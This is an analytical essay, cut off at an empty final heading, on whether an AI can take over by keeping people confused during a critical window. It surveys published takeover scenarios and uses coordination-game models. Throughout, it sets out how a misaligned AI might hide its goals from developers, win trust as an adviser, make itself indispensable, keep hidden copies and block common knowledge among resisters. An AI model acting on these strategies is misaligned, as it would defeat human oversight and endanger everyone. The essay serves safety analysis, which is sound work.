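# Whether temporary information dominance during a critical window is enough for AI takeover

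## The argument and its terms

In an *AI takeover*, AI systems gain control that humanity can no longer take back. AI safety researchers discuss it mostly in connection with misaligned AI, meaning systems that pursue goals their developers did not intend. People who learn that an AI system is seizing power can warn one another and act together. An AI that controlled everything people read, hear and say could prevent this, but such control is hard to gain and even harder to maintain. Some defenders of takeover scenarios therefore make the more modest claim that the AI only needs to keep people confused until it is too late to resist.

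The claim is part of a dispute over whether people would notice a takeover and fight back. According to an essay in Noema magazine, any path to extinction by a rogue AI would pass through checkpoints that would help people identify the danger. In *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* (Scientific American, 2025), Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the RAND Corporation, reported that his team thought it very hard, though possible, for an AI to kill every human being through nuclear war, pathogens or climate change. The AI would have to adopt extinction as a goal, control the physical systems that create the threat, persuade humans to help while hiding its actions for long enough, and keep operating without human support.

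The Existential Risk Observatory, a group that campaigns on such risks, answered in *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* (2025) that Vermeer had set the wrong bar, because whoever takes power by force seldom kills the whole population. After the bombing of Rotterdam in 1940 killed about 1,150 people, a country of nine million surrendered. An AI in firm control could pursue any goal afterwards, however long it took. The example supports the point about the bar but does little for the claim about confusion. The Dutch understood their situation well enough, since by the Observatory's own account they gave up because they considered further resistance meaningless.

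Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster of AI development, argues in *The date of AI Takeover is not the day the AI takes over* that the date that matters is the "point of no return", when those trying to reduce the risk can no longer reduce it much. This may come years before AIs take over in the usual sense of holding political control of the world, giving orders and monopolising violence. If he is right, a warning can be accurate and public but still come too late to help.

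### Buterin's three preconditions

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, argues that defenders could use advanced AI too. Buterin (2025), in *My response to AI 2027*, answers a scenario that Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others published that April. In its darker ending, a superintelligent system called Consensus-1 kills almost everyone in 2030. Buterin expects such systems to arrive later than in the scenario, but he argues within its assumptions. He objects that the leading AI gains near-divine powers while everyone else's defences stay roughly where they are, in a world that has supposedly cured cancer and ageing by 2029. He reasons that if the strongest AI can cover the prairies with factories by 2030, the second-strongest can put sensors, lamps and air filters into buildings. He guesses that several such measures together would cut airborne disease transmission by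 a factor of 10 to 20.

Defences of this kind protect more than a few hobbyists only if three preconditions hold:

1. Local authorities, human or AI, run physical security, and they are not all puppets of the leading AI.
2. The leading AI cannot hack the defences of every other country or city and disable them at once.
3. The leading AI does not control the "global infosphere" so completely that nobody wants to do the work of defending themselves.

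Buterin thinks the outcome for physical security depends on choices that governments make in the next few years. He spends more effort on hacking and information, because pessimists tend to consider defence hopeless in both. On information, he proposes a "less monolithic info ecosystem", with more independent places where people get news and argue about it. He sees the fragmentation of social media, though chaotic, as a step in that direction. He also proposes AI that runs on a person's own device and serves that person's interests. An early pilot is a Taiwanese app that checks messages for scams and rumours on the user's phone. With such AI, a superhuman persuader would have to convince a person helped by an analyser only slightly weaker than the persuader.

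He doubts that everyone could have such tools in time, so he settles for equipping the people who make the decisions. He calls his arguments speculative. They don't require humans to win outright, because an AI that already holds a comfortable position has something to lose, and a high probability of even partial failure might deter it from attacking. Such an AI would want to be fairly sure beforehand that the confusion would last.

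Kokotajlo's (2025) main objection in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027* was about timing. In the scenario, nobody learns how to make AIs loyal to anyone. If academics or minor companies work it out in 2028, they are too late, and the leading AI may be obstructing them by then. He expected some employees of the leading company to conclude that their AI was "evil" but be unable to build a consensus. In the same discussion, Abram Demski added that AIs would develop the defensive technologies, and that the best AIs would be allied against humans. Those AIs could fail to produce whatever would stop them, or produce a poor version. He thought Buterin's picture needs a far more multipolar world than the scenario contains.

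Tom Davidson disagreed with both. He argued that an AI that held back good defensive ideas would risk giving itself away, because its developers could ask it for the 50 most promising lines of defence and compare its answer with a list that human experts had drawn up separately. He admitted that a company was unlikely to do this. Kokotajlo feared that well-behaved AIs six months behind the leader would lose, but Davidson thought a six-month lag was tolerable because broad physical infrastructure takes years to roll out. Neither offers measurements to support his view of the timing.

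### The rejoinder, premise by premise

Thane Ruthenis makes a more general case against relying on human resistance in *Humanity vs AGI will never look like humanity vs AGI* (2023). (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches people across most intellectual work.) Ruthenis argues that the conflict would never look like a war between humanity and a machine to the people living through it. Real threats are ambiguous, like a whiff of smoke that may be somebody's cooking, whereas in films everyone can see that the machine is evil and that everyone else sees it too. A person who acts drastically on a doubtful sign risks looking foolish or doing harm, and feels that risk more keenly than a vague prospect of death. An AI that stayed useful to many people, and had a respectable reason for each step, could keep people in doubt almost to the end. In Ruthenis's view, the difference between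 90% and 99% confidence matters enormously for collective action.

He also asks who the "we" would be in "we would shut it down", since there is no world government. An AI could make itself attractive to a political movement, a firm or a foreign state, turning any call for extreme measures into a partisan cause. It would change the situation faster than its opponents could settle on a response, which in military terms is getting inside their "OODA loop" (the cycle of observing, orienting, deciding and acting). Ruthenis thinks an AI only slightly cleverer than people might manage this.

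Neither he nor Kokotajlo sets the rejoinder to Buterin out step by step, but between them they supply most of its parts. As premises and a conclusion it runs:

1. Stopping an AI takeover requires many capable actors to coordinate.
2. They can coordinate only on information that they share and trust.
3. The acts that decide the outcome take a short time.
4. Therefore an AI that disrupts shared and trusted information for a short time can take over, with no need for lasting control of what people know.

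Premise 1 has exceptions. If the AI still runs on machines that one company can switch off, the company can do so without anyone else's agreement. The premise becomes stronger as the AI spreads across owners and countries, or gains human protectors.

The difficulty with premise 2 is how many people must share information for resistance to work. If resistance takes a mobilised public, the AI has to confuse a great many people and has many chances of missing someone. If a few dozen officials and engineers are enough, the AI has fewer people to confuse, but defenders also have fewer to warn and protect, which is why Buterin's fallback appeals to him.

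The word "short" in premise 3 is a problem. Even if the final moves take only a day, a day of confusion may not be enough, because preparations for those moves may have been visible for months. For the conclusion to follow, the disruption must last from the first sign that could have triggered an effective response until resistance is hopeless. This could take a day or two years, and the premises do not settle which. The argument also assumes that people can no longer reverse the takeover once the confusion ends.

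### How much control, and enough for what

Writers on both sides speak loosely of an AI "controlling information", and three different strengths of control hide in the phrase.

An *information monopoly* is lasting control over nearly everything people can learn and say to one another. Buterin's third precondition rules out something close to this, a public that no longer even wants to defend itself. *Temporary information dominance* is the ability, for a limited time, to keep enough key people ignorant, misled or unsure of one another that they do not act together. Most of the public's communication channels keep running, and many people may still be correctly informed. Mere confusion is weaker. Rumours, forgeries and contradictory reports circulate and people argue, but the key actors may still find each other and act. Every large crisis produces some confusion without anyone planning it.

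The rejoinder concerns temporary dominance, so evidence that an AI could not achieve a monopoly does not refute it, and evidence that an AI can spread convincing falsehoods is not enough to establish it. For this reason, Buterin and his critics are partly arguing about different claims. His remedy, a less monolithic ecosystem, is plainly aimed at monopoly. It is a separate question whether a *multipolar information environment*, one in which many independent channels, institutions and AI systems can each carry and check news, would also protect against a few days of dominance.

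"Enough" is also ambiguous. On the stronger reading, an AI with no other decisive advantage wins because temporary dominance leaves people confused. The Existential Risk Observatory comes close to this when it suggests that an AI might manipulate beliefs through social and traditional media so well that people do not resist at all. On the weaker reading, the AI already has the means to win if nobody interferes in time, and temporary dominance only has to keep people from interfering.

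There is little reason to accept the stronger reading, because confusion ends, and by then the AI must hold something that people cannot take back. Vermeer's list supports this in the case of extinction, since hiding for long enough is only one of several requirements he treats as indispensable. Ruthenis also relies on more than ambiguity. In his account, the AI gathers money, autonomy and allies while people hesitate, and can then counter lobbying with better lobbying and hacking with better security.

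Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, has argued for the other half of the weaker reading, the means. He holds that AIs with roughly human abilities could defeat all of humanity combined, mainly through their numbers and resources. By "defeat" he means that they could kill, enslave or confine everyone, and explicitly not that they would leave people less informed. He expects some warning signs, but notes that in civil wars and revolutions people quickly start fighting once they see a chance to win together. That speed could also help the defenders, since nearly everyone would have a reason to oppose an AI takeover, whereas the parties to a civil war want different things. But the defenders would still have to recognise the moment to act, and Ruthenis doubts that they could.

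### Two clocks

A takeover attempt has a *covert phase*, the hidden preparation, and an *overt phase*, the open moves that follow. The *critical window* runs from the first act that outsiders could detect to the *point of no return*, after which even well-informed and united resistance would fail. The window can open well before the covert phase ends, because the preparations may leave traces that nobody examines.

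This definition of "point of no return" is stricter than others in use. Ruthenis places it at the moment when humanity's "faltering attempts" to dislodge the AI would fail. One of Kokotajlo's examples is a world in which persuasion tools have so damaged public reasoning that no government will take the risk seriously. In both cases, people's disunity is part of what makes the situation hopeless. That is a reasonable way to talk about danger, but it would make the argument about confusion true by definition, since a sufficiently confused population would already be past the point of no return. Asking whether a united response could still succeed separates the AI's actual power from the delay that confusion causes.

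*Exposure* happens when someone outside the operation learns that it is happening. *Attribution* is establishing who or what is responsible, with enough confidence to act. A fact is *common knowledge* when everyone knows it, knows that the others know it, and so on. A warning may reach everyone without becoming common knowledge. For example, two ministries may hold the same report and each wait because it cannot tell whether the other believes it. *Coordinated resistance* is joint action by enough capable actors, such as governments, firms, armed forces and infrastructure operators, to stop the takeover. *Response time* runs from the first detectable act until that resistance takes effect, and includes noticing the act, attributing it, spreading the warning, deciding what to do and doing it. *Added delay* is how much longer the response takes because someone deliberately caused confusion.

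The takeover succeeds if the AI reaches the point of no return before coordinated resistance takes effect, and fails otherwise. Both times are measured from the first detectable act. Confusion is unnecessary if the AI moves so fast that even a clear-headed response would arrive too late, and insufficient if the AI needs so long that people stop it despite the delay that confusion causes. Temporary information dominance therefore decides the outcome only when people would have been in time without the delay but are too late with it. The dispute is about how wide that range of cases is.

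Keeping people confused may also slow the AI down. One reader objected to Ruthenis that concealing a conflict rules out many direct moves and takes effort and time, so a powerful AI might prefer to be blatant. Another reader treated speed and concealment as two ways to keep people from seeing the danger in time. An AI that hides may have to work in small steps, through intermediaries, and slowly enough to avoid notice, all of which would delay the point of no return. On timing alone, deception helps the AI only if it delays the human response by more than it delays the takeover.

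## What a takeover must complete inside the window

Confusion can help an AI take over only if the AI finishes its work before the confusion ends. The time it needs depends on how much it has prepared and on whether people could reverse its gains once they understood what had happened.

### Covert preparation and overt implementation

The division of a takeover into a hidden and an open phase comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014). The book describes an AI that first becomes far more capable than people by improving itself. During covert preparation, it works out a robust plan for achieving its long-term goals and may hide its intentions from its programmers so they don't shut it down. In overt implementation, it is so capable that it no longer needs to hide. *Superintelligence 8*, a reading-group guide to the chapter, adds that the AI might escape human control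 during the covert phase and might begin the overt phase by killing people to remove opposition.

In this version the AI stops hiding because resistance no longer matters. It passes the point of no return before the overt phase begins or with its first attack, so confusing people helps it only before that point, while it could still lose. The argument from temporary dominance is most interesting for an AI that has to act openly before it is safe from defeat.

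The more of a takeover an AI completes in secret, the less it has left to do in front of its opponents, but the longer it must keep the secret. Suppose, for illustration, that a takeover needs 12 months of work at full speed, and that working in secret halves the speed. An AI that does 90% of the work in secret hides for almost 22 months and then needs about five weeks in the open. If it does 99% in secret, it hides for almost 24 months and needs less than four days in the open. The two extra months of hiding shorten the open phase by about a month, but they also give the operation more time to leak. The example also assumes that an AI can do 99% of the work in secret, which is hard to believe if the work includes building something as large as a power station or an army.

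Some writers expect a very long covert phase. IAI's *A rogue superintelligence could wait decades before striking* argues that discussions of AI risk focus on swift moves and overlook patience. A digital system that does not age could plan over periods that people hardly consider relevant, and might prefer restraint. But waiting suits an AI that nobody is about to replace. Developers have been replacing their leading models every few months, so an AI planning decades ahead would first have to secure control over its successors.

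An AI can also work openly and with permission. If people trust it, they may let it design factories, run networks and advise ministers, and they will see all of this work but not its purpose. This approach suits large physical projects much better than secrecy does.

### Timings in published scenarios

Four accounts show how writers have divided the time in a takeover. AI 2027 has a "race" ending in which the company OpenBrain keeps using an AI that its researchers suspect. Karnofsky sketches routes for AIs with roughly human abilities. Alignment researcher Paul Christiano's talk *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover* (2023) describes a takeover by many AI systems at once. Joshua Clymer, a safety researcher at Redwood Research, wrote the story *How AI Takeover Might Happen in 2 years* (2025).

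| Account | Covert phase | Overt phase | What confusion does |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI 2027, race ending | About two and a half years, from September 2027 to early 2030, mostly as a trusted adviser and planner | About three months of permitted expansion, then most deaths within hours | Doubt about the AI's aims protects it in late 2027. Trust, and later force, settle the rest |
| Karnofsky, many AIs in use | No length given. The AIs mostly behave well while people deploy them | No length given. It starts once the AIs hold a base strong enough to attack from | People can see the base but cannot tell how dangerous it is. Force decides the end |
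| Karnofsky, few AIs in use | No length given. One AI gathers money, allies and computers behind ordinary-looking business | As above | Concealment protects the AI while it is small |
| Christiano | No length given, and perhaps no preparation at all. The AIs behave well until a joint takeover could succeed | No length given. More systems join as control slips | A war or other shock can cover the start. The AIs' hold on infrastructure decides the end |
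| Clymer | Part of a story of about two years that starts in early 2025 | The remainder of the two years | A cooperative façade, together with commercial and geopolitical rivalry, keeps people from acting on their concerns |

Of these accounts, AI 2027 describes the critical window in the most detail. In September 2027, monitoring at OpenBrain finds signs that a model called Agent-4 is working against its developers. In October, a whistleblower gives the safety team's memo to the *New York Times*. Congress sends subpoenas and foreign governments demand a pause. A committee of company and government representatives then votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4, because the evidence is circumstantial and a Chinese rival is only two months behind. By December, its successor, Agent-5, could plausibly attempt an open coup, but people probably could still "pull the plug", so it keeps winning their trust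 instead. AI 2027 describes that December as probably the last month in which humans had any plausible chance of controlling their future.

Measured this way, the window lasts three or four months and closes more than two years before the killing. Everyone had a warning during those months, since it was on the front page. Agent-5 controls the evidence that reaches a small committee. It has a good sense of what would make the committee stop, and makes sure that such evidence never appears. AI 2027 says the story would still work if Agent-5 were only as good at politics as a typical corporate lobbyist, so it does not rely on extraordinary powers of persuasion.

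December 2027 is probably too early for the strict point of no return, because the AIs have few machines of their own by then. New factories spread during 2028 and make a million robots a month by year's end. The political ability to decide on a shutdown is already gone by early 2028, because the officials who would decide rely on Agent-5 for advice. By late 2029 everyone knows that the AIs could overpower them. The strict point of no return therefore lies between December 2027 and late 2029, and the window lasts from a few months to about two years.

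Confusion plays a different role in Karnofsky's account. He calculates that the computing power needed to train the first human-level AI could afterwards run several hundred million copies of it for about a year. But he concedes that if everyone saw what the copies were doing, people could attack or switch off the few places that house most of them. The AIs therefore need somewhere to operate that is safe from shutdown, which they might get through human allies or by deceiving the firms that run them. Once they have it, outsiders would see AIs gathering resources and behaving badly but couldn't tell how serious it was, and might hesitate to attack, as they hesitate to attack many small countries. This is the clearest case in which uncertainty gives an AI the time it needs, here long enough to build up an arsenal.

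Christiano starts from a world in which AI systems already write most code, run data centres and factories, and do most of the monitoring of other AI systems. If one of them misbehaves, the others can stop it or alert people. Each has reason to join a takeover only if it expects the rest to join, so obedience and general revolt are both stable. A war could tip the systems from obedience to revolt by making problems harder for people to detect and correct. So could a cascade, in which some systems act strangely, others conclude that human control is failing, and more join. He called such outcomes fairly plausible, in the range of tens of percent. In this account, an AI doesn't have to cause the confusion itself, because a war started by humans would be enough. A cascade is also unlikely to surprise anyone, because the first systems defect in view of everyone else. It works only because the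 systems that would have to respond are themselves deciding which side to take.

In Clymer's story, people worry that a model called U3 may be misaligned and that they can't read its thoughts. Competition leads them to ignore these worries while U3 quietly gains control of its developer's infrastructure. In AI 2027, too, people have suspicions that nobody acts on.

Where confusion matters in the four accounts, it is mostly doubt about what an AI wants, and it lasts for months or years. None of the accounts depends on a few days of disrupted news. Their agreement is weak evidence about real durations, because all four were written to show how a takeover could succeed. Kokotajlo and his co-authors say they are not particularly attached to their version and explored many others.

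### How fast the software steps can go

The claim that an AI could act too fast for people to respond is most convincing for software. Marcus Hutchins, the security researcher who stopped the WannaCry ransomware worm in 2017, thinks it is exaggerated even there. In *Machine Speed is a lie* (2026), published on his site MalwareTech, he rejects the idea that AI has started a new era of "machine speed" attacks that only AI can stop. Autonomous attacks are decades old. In 2003 the SQL Slammer worm doubled its infections every 8.5 seconds and reached almost every vulnerable system within ten minutes. Language models are slow by comparison. Hutchins writes that WannaCry could have infected hundreds of systems in the time a chatbot takes to answer "hello".

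People still do one part of an intrusion by hand, which is getting from one compromised computer to control of a whole network. According to the security company CrowdStrike, intruders in 2025 took an average of 29 minutes to get from a first foothold to another computer or a higher level of access, and the fastest took 27 seconds. Hutchins points out that the average was already falling steadily before generative AI became widely available, and that CrowdStrike offers little evidence that AI is causing the fall. He also cites a test by the UK's AI Security Institute in which Anthropic's Mythos Preview took full control of a simulated company network in 3 of 10 attempts. The network was deliberately vulnerable and had no defenders.

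That test is Hutchins's weakest evidence about the future. He says the success rate was still climbing when the budget ran out, and developers have released stronger models since. His argument about motives also does not apply to takeover. He thinks criminals neglect AI because they choose the easiest methods and already succeed without it, but an AI trying to seize power would choose its methods for other reasons. Hutchins himself guesses that "all bets are going to be off" for AI-run security centres if attackers adopt sophisticated AI at scale.

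His history confirms that software can spread faster than people can decide how to respond. Slammer had nearly finished spreading before anyone could have met to discuss it. If only software steps remained, the overt phase of a takeover could last minutes. But none of these worms gave its maker lasting power over a country, so the speed of an attack is little evidence of how long its gains would last.

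For defence, Hutchins recommends closing off the routes in advance, because an attacker's speed doesn't help against a barrier that is already there. Buterin reaches a similar view from more futuristic assumptions. He expects software to favour defenders in the long run, because developers with good bug-finding AI will find the flaws before they release the code. He grants that in the short term, an attacker who alone had a superintelligent bug finder would find many flaws. A takeover attempt would probably fall in such a period, so its chances depend heavily on how soon other people get comparable tools.

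### How fast the physical steps can go

An AI needs electricity, spare parts and someone to do repairs, and it needs force to hold power against armed opponents. The computer scientist Ernest Davis, quoted in *Superintelligence 8*, objects that Bostrom assumes a large gain in intelligence must bring an equally large gain in power. Davis argues that much larger increases in brain size before humans appeared had no such effect, and suggests that a supercomputer may be to a person what an elephant is to a mouse.

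AI 2027 gives an unusually explicit estimate of how fast a robot economy could grow. It puts the doubling time at about a year if the robot economy had to manage without people, and less if it traded with them. The estimate comes from comparing several growth rates. The human economy doubles about every twenty years, a car factory can produce about its own weight in cars in less than a year, and plants and insects can double in weeks.

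An AI that starts with 1% of the industrial base it needs must double it between six and seven times. That takes more than six and a half years if each doubling takes a year, about 20 months if each takes three months, and about 20 weeks if each takes three weeks. Even 20 weeks is far longer than a few days of confusion. The scenario avoids this delay by having people do much of the building, so the slow work is finished before the AI acts openly. Investors put in trillions of dollars, governments waive regulations and workers move to the new zones for high salaries.

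RAND's *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the study behind Vermeer's article, tested the hardest version of the physical task, killing everyone. According to The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025), the study found that AI was unlikely at present to wipe out humanity on its own, but could cause considerable devastation if someone programmed it to, gave it enough access to critical systems and granted it the power to make decisions. Vermeer's account in Scientific American adds that the AI would need to keep operating without human support. People hand over access and decision-making power, usually well before any attack, so the study is more informative about what must be in place beforehand than about how long the open phase would last.

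Vermeer's last condition is also stricter for extinction than for takeover. An AI that kills everyone must immediately run its own power stations, while an AI that rules can keep people working in them, by threat or through human allies, and so needs much less machinery at the start. But it still depends on workers who could stop cooperating. Moving early in this way shortens the preparation but delays the point at which the takeover becomes irreversible, possibly until well after the first days of confusion.

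Buterin doubts the "clean victory" in the final hours of AI 2027, which requires a biological agent to reach almost everyone without raising an alarm. The scenario doesn't specify how long this spread takes. Buterin argues that widespread monitoring of the environment for unfamiliar viruses would make a silent spread very doubtful. Other weapons in the scenario, such as small drones, could not produce a sudden and complete victory either, and it is easier to see how to defend against them. He calls a full biological war with an AI extremely dangerous, but argues that there would be survivors who knew they were at war.

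Kokotajlo accepted part of this. He replied that good defences might prevent a single decisive strike but would not stop the AI from winning the war that followed. A France with an unhackable power grid would still have to defeat an army of robots built by the world's two largest economies. That is surely right on his assumptions, but the AI then wins because of an army that took years to build with human consent, and once it has that army it hardly needs to keep anyone confused.

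### What people could undo

Whether a short window is decisive depends on what people have left once they understand what has happened. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) defines permanent disempowerment as losing both meaningful influence over civilisation's long-term course and any realistic means of restoring it. Handing decisions to AI does not by itself meet this definition, because people may keep the right to decide, the option of replacing the system and institutions that can revise the arrangement.

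Gains that rest on human cooperation are the easiest to reverse. Money, contracts, official posts and a reputation for good advice are useful only while banks, courts and colleagues honour them. A member of the reading group behind *Superintelligence 8* worried that a trading AI might collect a large share of the world's wealth, and another answered that the world would close its stock markets rather than tolerate this. That may overestimate how readily governments would act, but the AI's wealth would last only as long as they allowed it. Human coups can also collapse once soldiers and officials stop obeying. An AI would want to turn such gains into something harder to reverse before it was exposed, for instance by buying hardware.

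Control over computers is harder to reverse completely. People can switch off a data centre whose location they know, but they may be unable to tell whether a copy of the AI survives elsewhere. As a modest example, Hutchins's intervention in 2017 stopped the WannaCry ransomware, but the worm still attempts to spread today, although everyone in the field knows about it. Hutchins also describes attackers who return to a network because its owners removed them without replacing the stolen passwords. A hidden copy of a very capable AI would be a serious danger, but survival alone would not let it govern anyone. It would have to begin again with few resources, against people who now knew what to look for.

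If AI systems run the power grid, hospitals and supply chains, as in Christiano's starting world, people may still depend on them after their deception is fully exposed, because a shutdown would kill many people. A united population could accept those deaths and win, so this is not necessarily past the point of no return. In practice, governments might disagree for a long time about whether to accept them. Making itself indispensable could therefore help an AI even after its deception has failed.

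Exposing an AI's lies does not remove its weapons, defended territory or self-maintaining factories, or bring back the people it has killed. These are the gains most likely to make a takeover permanent, and apart from killing, they are also the slowest to acquire. A few days of confusion can therefore be decisive only if the AI already has such gains or can use those days to seize something equivalent, such as command of weapons that people have already built and connected. The second case is more troubling for defenders because the AI would need only a software step instead of years of construction. Whether an AI could do this depends largely on how much force people have placed under automated control.

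Defenders can also use the difference between reversible and irreversible acts. Hutchins advises companies to let some alarms disconnect a computer immediately and to investigate afterwards, because they can always reconnect the computer but cannot "un-ransom a network". The same reasoning favours briefly shutting down a suspect AI on evidence too weak to justify permanent measures. This argument weakens as dependence on the AI grows, because even a brief shutdown then does lasting harm.

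### Whether partial failure would deter an attempt

Buterin hopes that an AI in a comfortable position would not risk an attack that might partly fail. A simple calculation shows when this would hold. Let full control be worth 1 to the AI, its present position *v*, and its position after a failed attempt *f*. If the attempt succeeds with probability *p*, the AI does better by trying when

*p* + (1 − *p*)*f* > *v*, which means *p* > (*v* − *f*)/(1 − *f*).

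An AI that values its present position at 0.9 and would lose everything by failing needs a chance of success above 90%. Even modest defences would deter it, and it would want to be very sure that people would stay confused. If it expects its developers to replace it soon, its present position might be worth only 0.1, and a chance above 10% would be enough. Kokotajlo's reply about the robot army amounts to a claim about *f*. If a failed first strike leaves the AI fighting a war that it will probably win, *f* might be 0.8, and even an AI that values its present position at 0.9 would attack if the first strike had more than a 50% chance of success. These values are only illustrative, but they show that Kokotajlo and Buterin differ over *f*. Buterin's deterrent requires defenders who can punish a failed attempt as well as survive it.

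Deterrence works once in AI 2027, when Agent-5 holds back from a coup in December 2027. It then uses the delay to gather the power that makes resistance hopeless. Later its successor, Consensus-1, waits unusually long to be sure of success, and most people take the wait as proof that the AI is safe. A delay helps people only if their position improves faster than the AI's during it.

The calculation also assumes an AI that weighs its long-term prospects. Christiano describes systems that might want only thirty seconds' control over their own reward. They would not wait for good odds, and their small, local failures would give people valuable evidence. He sees danger in the response to those failures. If developers train AI systems to avoid every kind of misbehaviour that people have caught and corrected, the systems may become honest, or they may learn to misbehave only when nobody can correct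 it. In the second case, fewer failed attempts would be a bad sign, because the remaining attempts would be the ones large enough to succeed.

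## Why confusion keeps willing resisters from acting together

Before the point of no return, a united response would stop the AI, but people may fail to unite even if they all want to resist. An official who orders a shutdown that nobody else supports may achieve nothing and lose their job, or worse. So everyone has a reason to wait for others to act first. Economists have studied this problem in bank runs, currency crises and revolutions, and their models help show how much confusion is enough to keep people from acting together.

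### Knowing a fact and knowing that others know it

Officials who each receive the same report in private are like the two ministries in the earlier example. If someone reads the report aloud to all of them in one room, each also sees the others hear it. Michael Chwe's book *Rational Ritual* (2001) explains public ceremonies in the same way. People who attend learn something and also learn that everyone else there has learned it, which makes it easier to act together afterwards.

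*Crisis without Collapse* (Ova, 2026), a preprint by an independent researcher, applies the idea to revolutions. Ova argues that city squares, single-channel broadcasting and networks of Friday prayers give people public signals of discontent, but personalised feeds do not, so a million people can hold the same grievance without knowing that others share it. Ova's assumption that such feeds carry no public sign of discontent is too strong, since users can see how many others have shared a post, and a big enough story still reaches nearly everyone.

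Private messages are a poor substitute for a public announcement, as the economist Ariel Rubinstein showed in 1989 with his "e-mail game". Suppose two companies, North and South, each supply half the power for a rogue AI's computers, and the AI stops only if both cut it off. A company that acts alone loses as much as it would gain from joint success. North finds proof of the threat, and its computer automatically sends the proof to South. South's computer acknowledges it, North's computer acknowledges the acknowledgement, and so on. Each message has a 1% chance of getting lost, and the exchange ends when one does. South does nothing if it hears nothing, because such threats are rare.

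Suppose North has sent the proof and received no reply. Either the proof got lost (a 1% chance) or it arrived and the reply got lost (0.99%). North must therefore put the chance that South knows nothing at slightly over 50%, which is too high to risk acting. Now suppose South has received the proof and acknowledged it, but has heard nothing more. South's acknowledgement is slightly more likely to have got lost than North's answer. If the acknowledgement got lost, North is in the position just described and will not act, so South does not risk acting either. The same reasoning applies after ten messages or a hundred, so neither company acts, even though both know about the threat and each knows that the other knows.

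Real managers would surely act after a few confirmations, because hardly anyone reasons through a hundred steps. They could also phone each other, and two people who hear each other agree come very close to common knowledge. The example matters more if they cannot be sure whom they are talking to, because then the call needs confirming too, like any other message.

### The regime-change game

The e-mail game has two players. For larger groups, economists use a game of regime change. *Dynamic Global Games of Regime Change* (Angeletos, Hellwig and Pavan, 2007) sets out its standard form. A very large number of actors decide at the same time whether to resist an incumbent, which falls if the share who resist reaches *θ*, a measure of its strength. An actor who resists gets 1 − *t* if the incumbent falls and −*t* if it survives, where *t*, between 0 and 1, is the burden of resisting. An actor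 who stays out gets 0. An actor therefore resists if it thinks the chance of success is at least *t*.

In a takeover, the AI is the incumbent, and *θ* rises as it gains weapons, territory and allies. The point of no return comes when *θ* passes 1, because from then on the AI would survive even if everyone resisted.

Suppose first that *θ* is common knowledge and lies between 0 and 1. If everyone expects the others to resist, each person does better by resisting, and the incumbent falls. If everyone expects the others to stay out, each person does better by staying out, and the incumbent survives. Both outcomes are equilibria, meaning that nobody gains by changing course alone. Depending on what people expect, an incumbent that 5% of the population could bring down can survive, and one that it would take 95% to bring down can fall.

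Now suppose that each actor sees only a private and slightly inaccurate estimate of *θ*. Only one equilibrium is left. Actors resist if their estimate is below some cutoff, and the incumbent falls if its true strength is below a threshold *θ*\*. To find the threshold, consider an actor whose estimate lies exactly at the cutoff. This actor cannot tell whether other people's estimates are mostly higher or mostly lower, so every share of resisters from 0 to 100% seems equally likely. The chance that the share reaches *θ*\* is then 1 − *θ*\*. An actor at the cutoff must be indifferent between resisting and staying out, so this chance equals the cost:

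1 − *θ*\* = *t*, and therefore *θ*\* = 1 − *t*.

If resisting costs 0.1, resistance succeeds whenever it needs 90% of the actors or fewer, but at a cost of 0.7 that limit falls to 30%.

Suppose *t* = 0.7 and resistance by 40% of the actors would stop the AI. With common knowledge of this, they could all resist and win easily. But suppose each actor's estimate of the share needed can be off by up to 0.05 in either direction, with every error in that range equally likely. *The Welfare Effects of Policy Signalling in a Regime Change Game* (Lukyanov, 2025) gives a formula for the cutoff with errors of this kind, and here the cutoff is 0.28. The actors' estimates lie between 0.35 and 0.45, all above the cutoff, so nobody resists, even though every actor knows that half of them would be enough.

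Willing resisters hold back because of what they think about one another. An actor whose estimate is above 0.98 stays out whatever the others do, because resistance may well be impossible. Actors with slightly lower estimates know that some of the others may be in that position, which makes success less likely, so everyone above 0.92 stays out too. The same reasoning lowers the limit to 0.86, and then step by step to 0.28. Nobody in the example has an estimate near 0.98, but nobody can rule out such an estimate at every level of reasoning about what others think that others think. Everyone knows that 50% would be enough, and everyone knows that everyone knows that 60% would be enough. Each further level adds ten points, and at the seventh it is no longer certain that resistance can succeed at all.

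The errors can be small. Edmond (2011), in *Information Manipulation, Coordination, and Regime Change*, derives the same threshold for errors that follow a bell curve, however wide the curve is, provided people start without strong shared beliefs about the incumbent. So it would be enough for an AI to deprive people of a signal that they all trust and know they share. In this version of the game, also making their private estimates less accurate would gain the AI nothing.

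### Why a public signal helps so much

Suppose that everyone also sees the same report on the incumbent's strength, and knows that everyone sees it. Actors can now base their expectations of one another on the report, which can bring back two equilibria if the report is accurate enough compared with the private estimates. According to Angeletos and colleagues, there is a single equilibrium only if the typical private error is no more than about 2.5 times the square of the typical public error. If the report's typical error is 0.1, the typical private error can be at most about 0.025, so private estimates must be about four times as accurate as the report to prevent two equilibria. The more accurate the report, the larger this ratio must be.

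An imperfect public source may be enough for defenders to coordinate. A court finding, a joint statement by several governments or a live demonstration could help them more than much better evidence that reaches each ministry separately. But a public signal only makes coordinated resistance possible. There is still an equilibrium in which nobody resists, and a trusted report that the AI is very strong can bring it about. An AI therefore has a reason to take control of trusted public sources or destroy trust in them.

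A promise of information can sometimes make resistance the only equilibrium, rather than just a possible one. Koh, Sanguanmoo and Uzui (2024), in *Informational Puts*, study groups whose members reconsider their actions at random times and can see what the others have done. A planner who wants everyone to choose a particular action stays silent as long as people keep to it, and promises to release public information if too many give up. That information will very probably make people slightly more confident, but has a small chance of making them much more pessimistic. A chain of such signals can lead people back to the desired action step by step. Because everyone foresees this, the planner's preferred outcome becomes the only equilibrium, and the planner never has a reason to break the promise.

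A trusted body that monitors AI might use this method to hold a coalition together. The result requires that people have time to reconsider. It also requires that they believe what the planner publishes, see the same signals and know how many others have joined, and temporary information dominance would attack these three conditions. The planner can prefer either action, so a government, or an AI that people trust, could use the same method to keep people from resisting.

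### What people do in the laboratory

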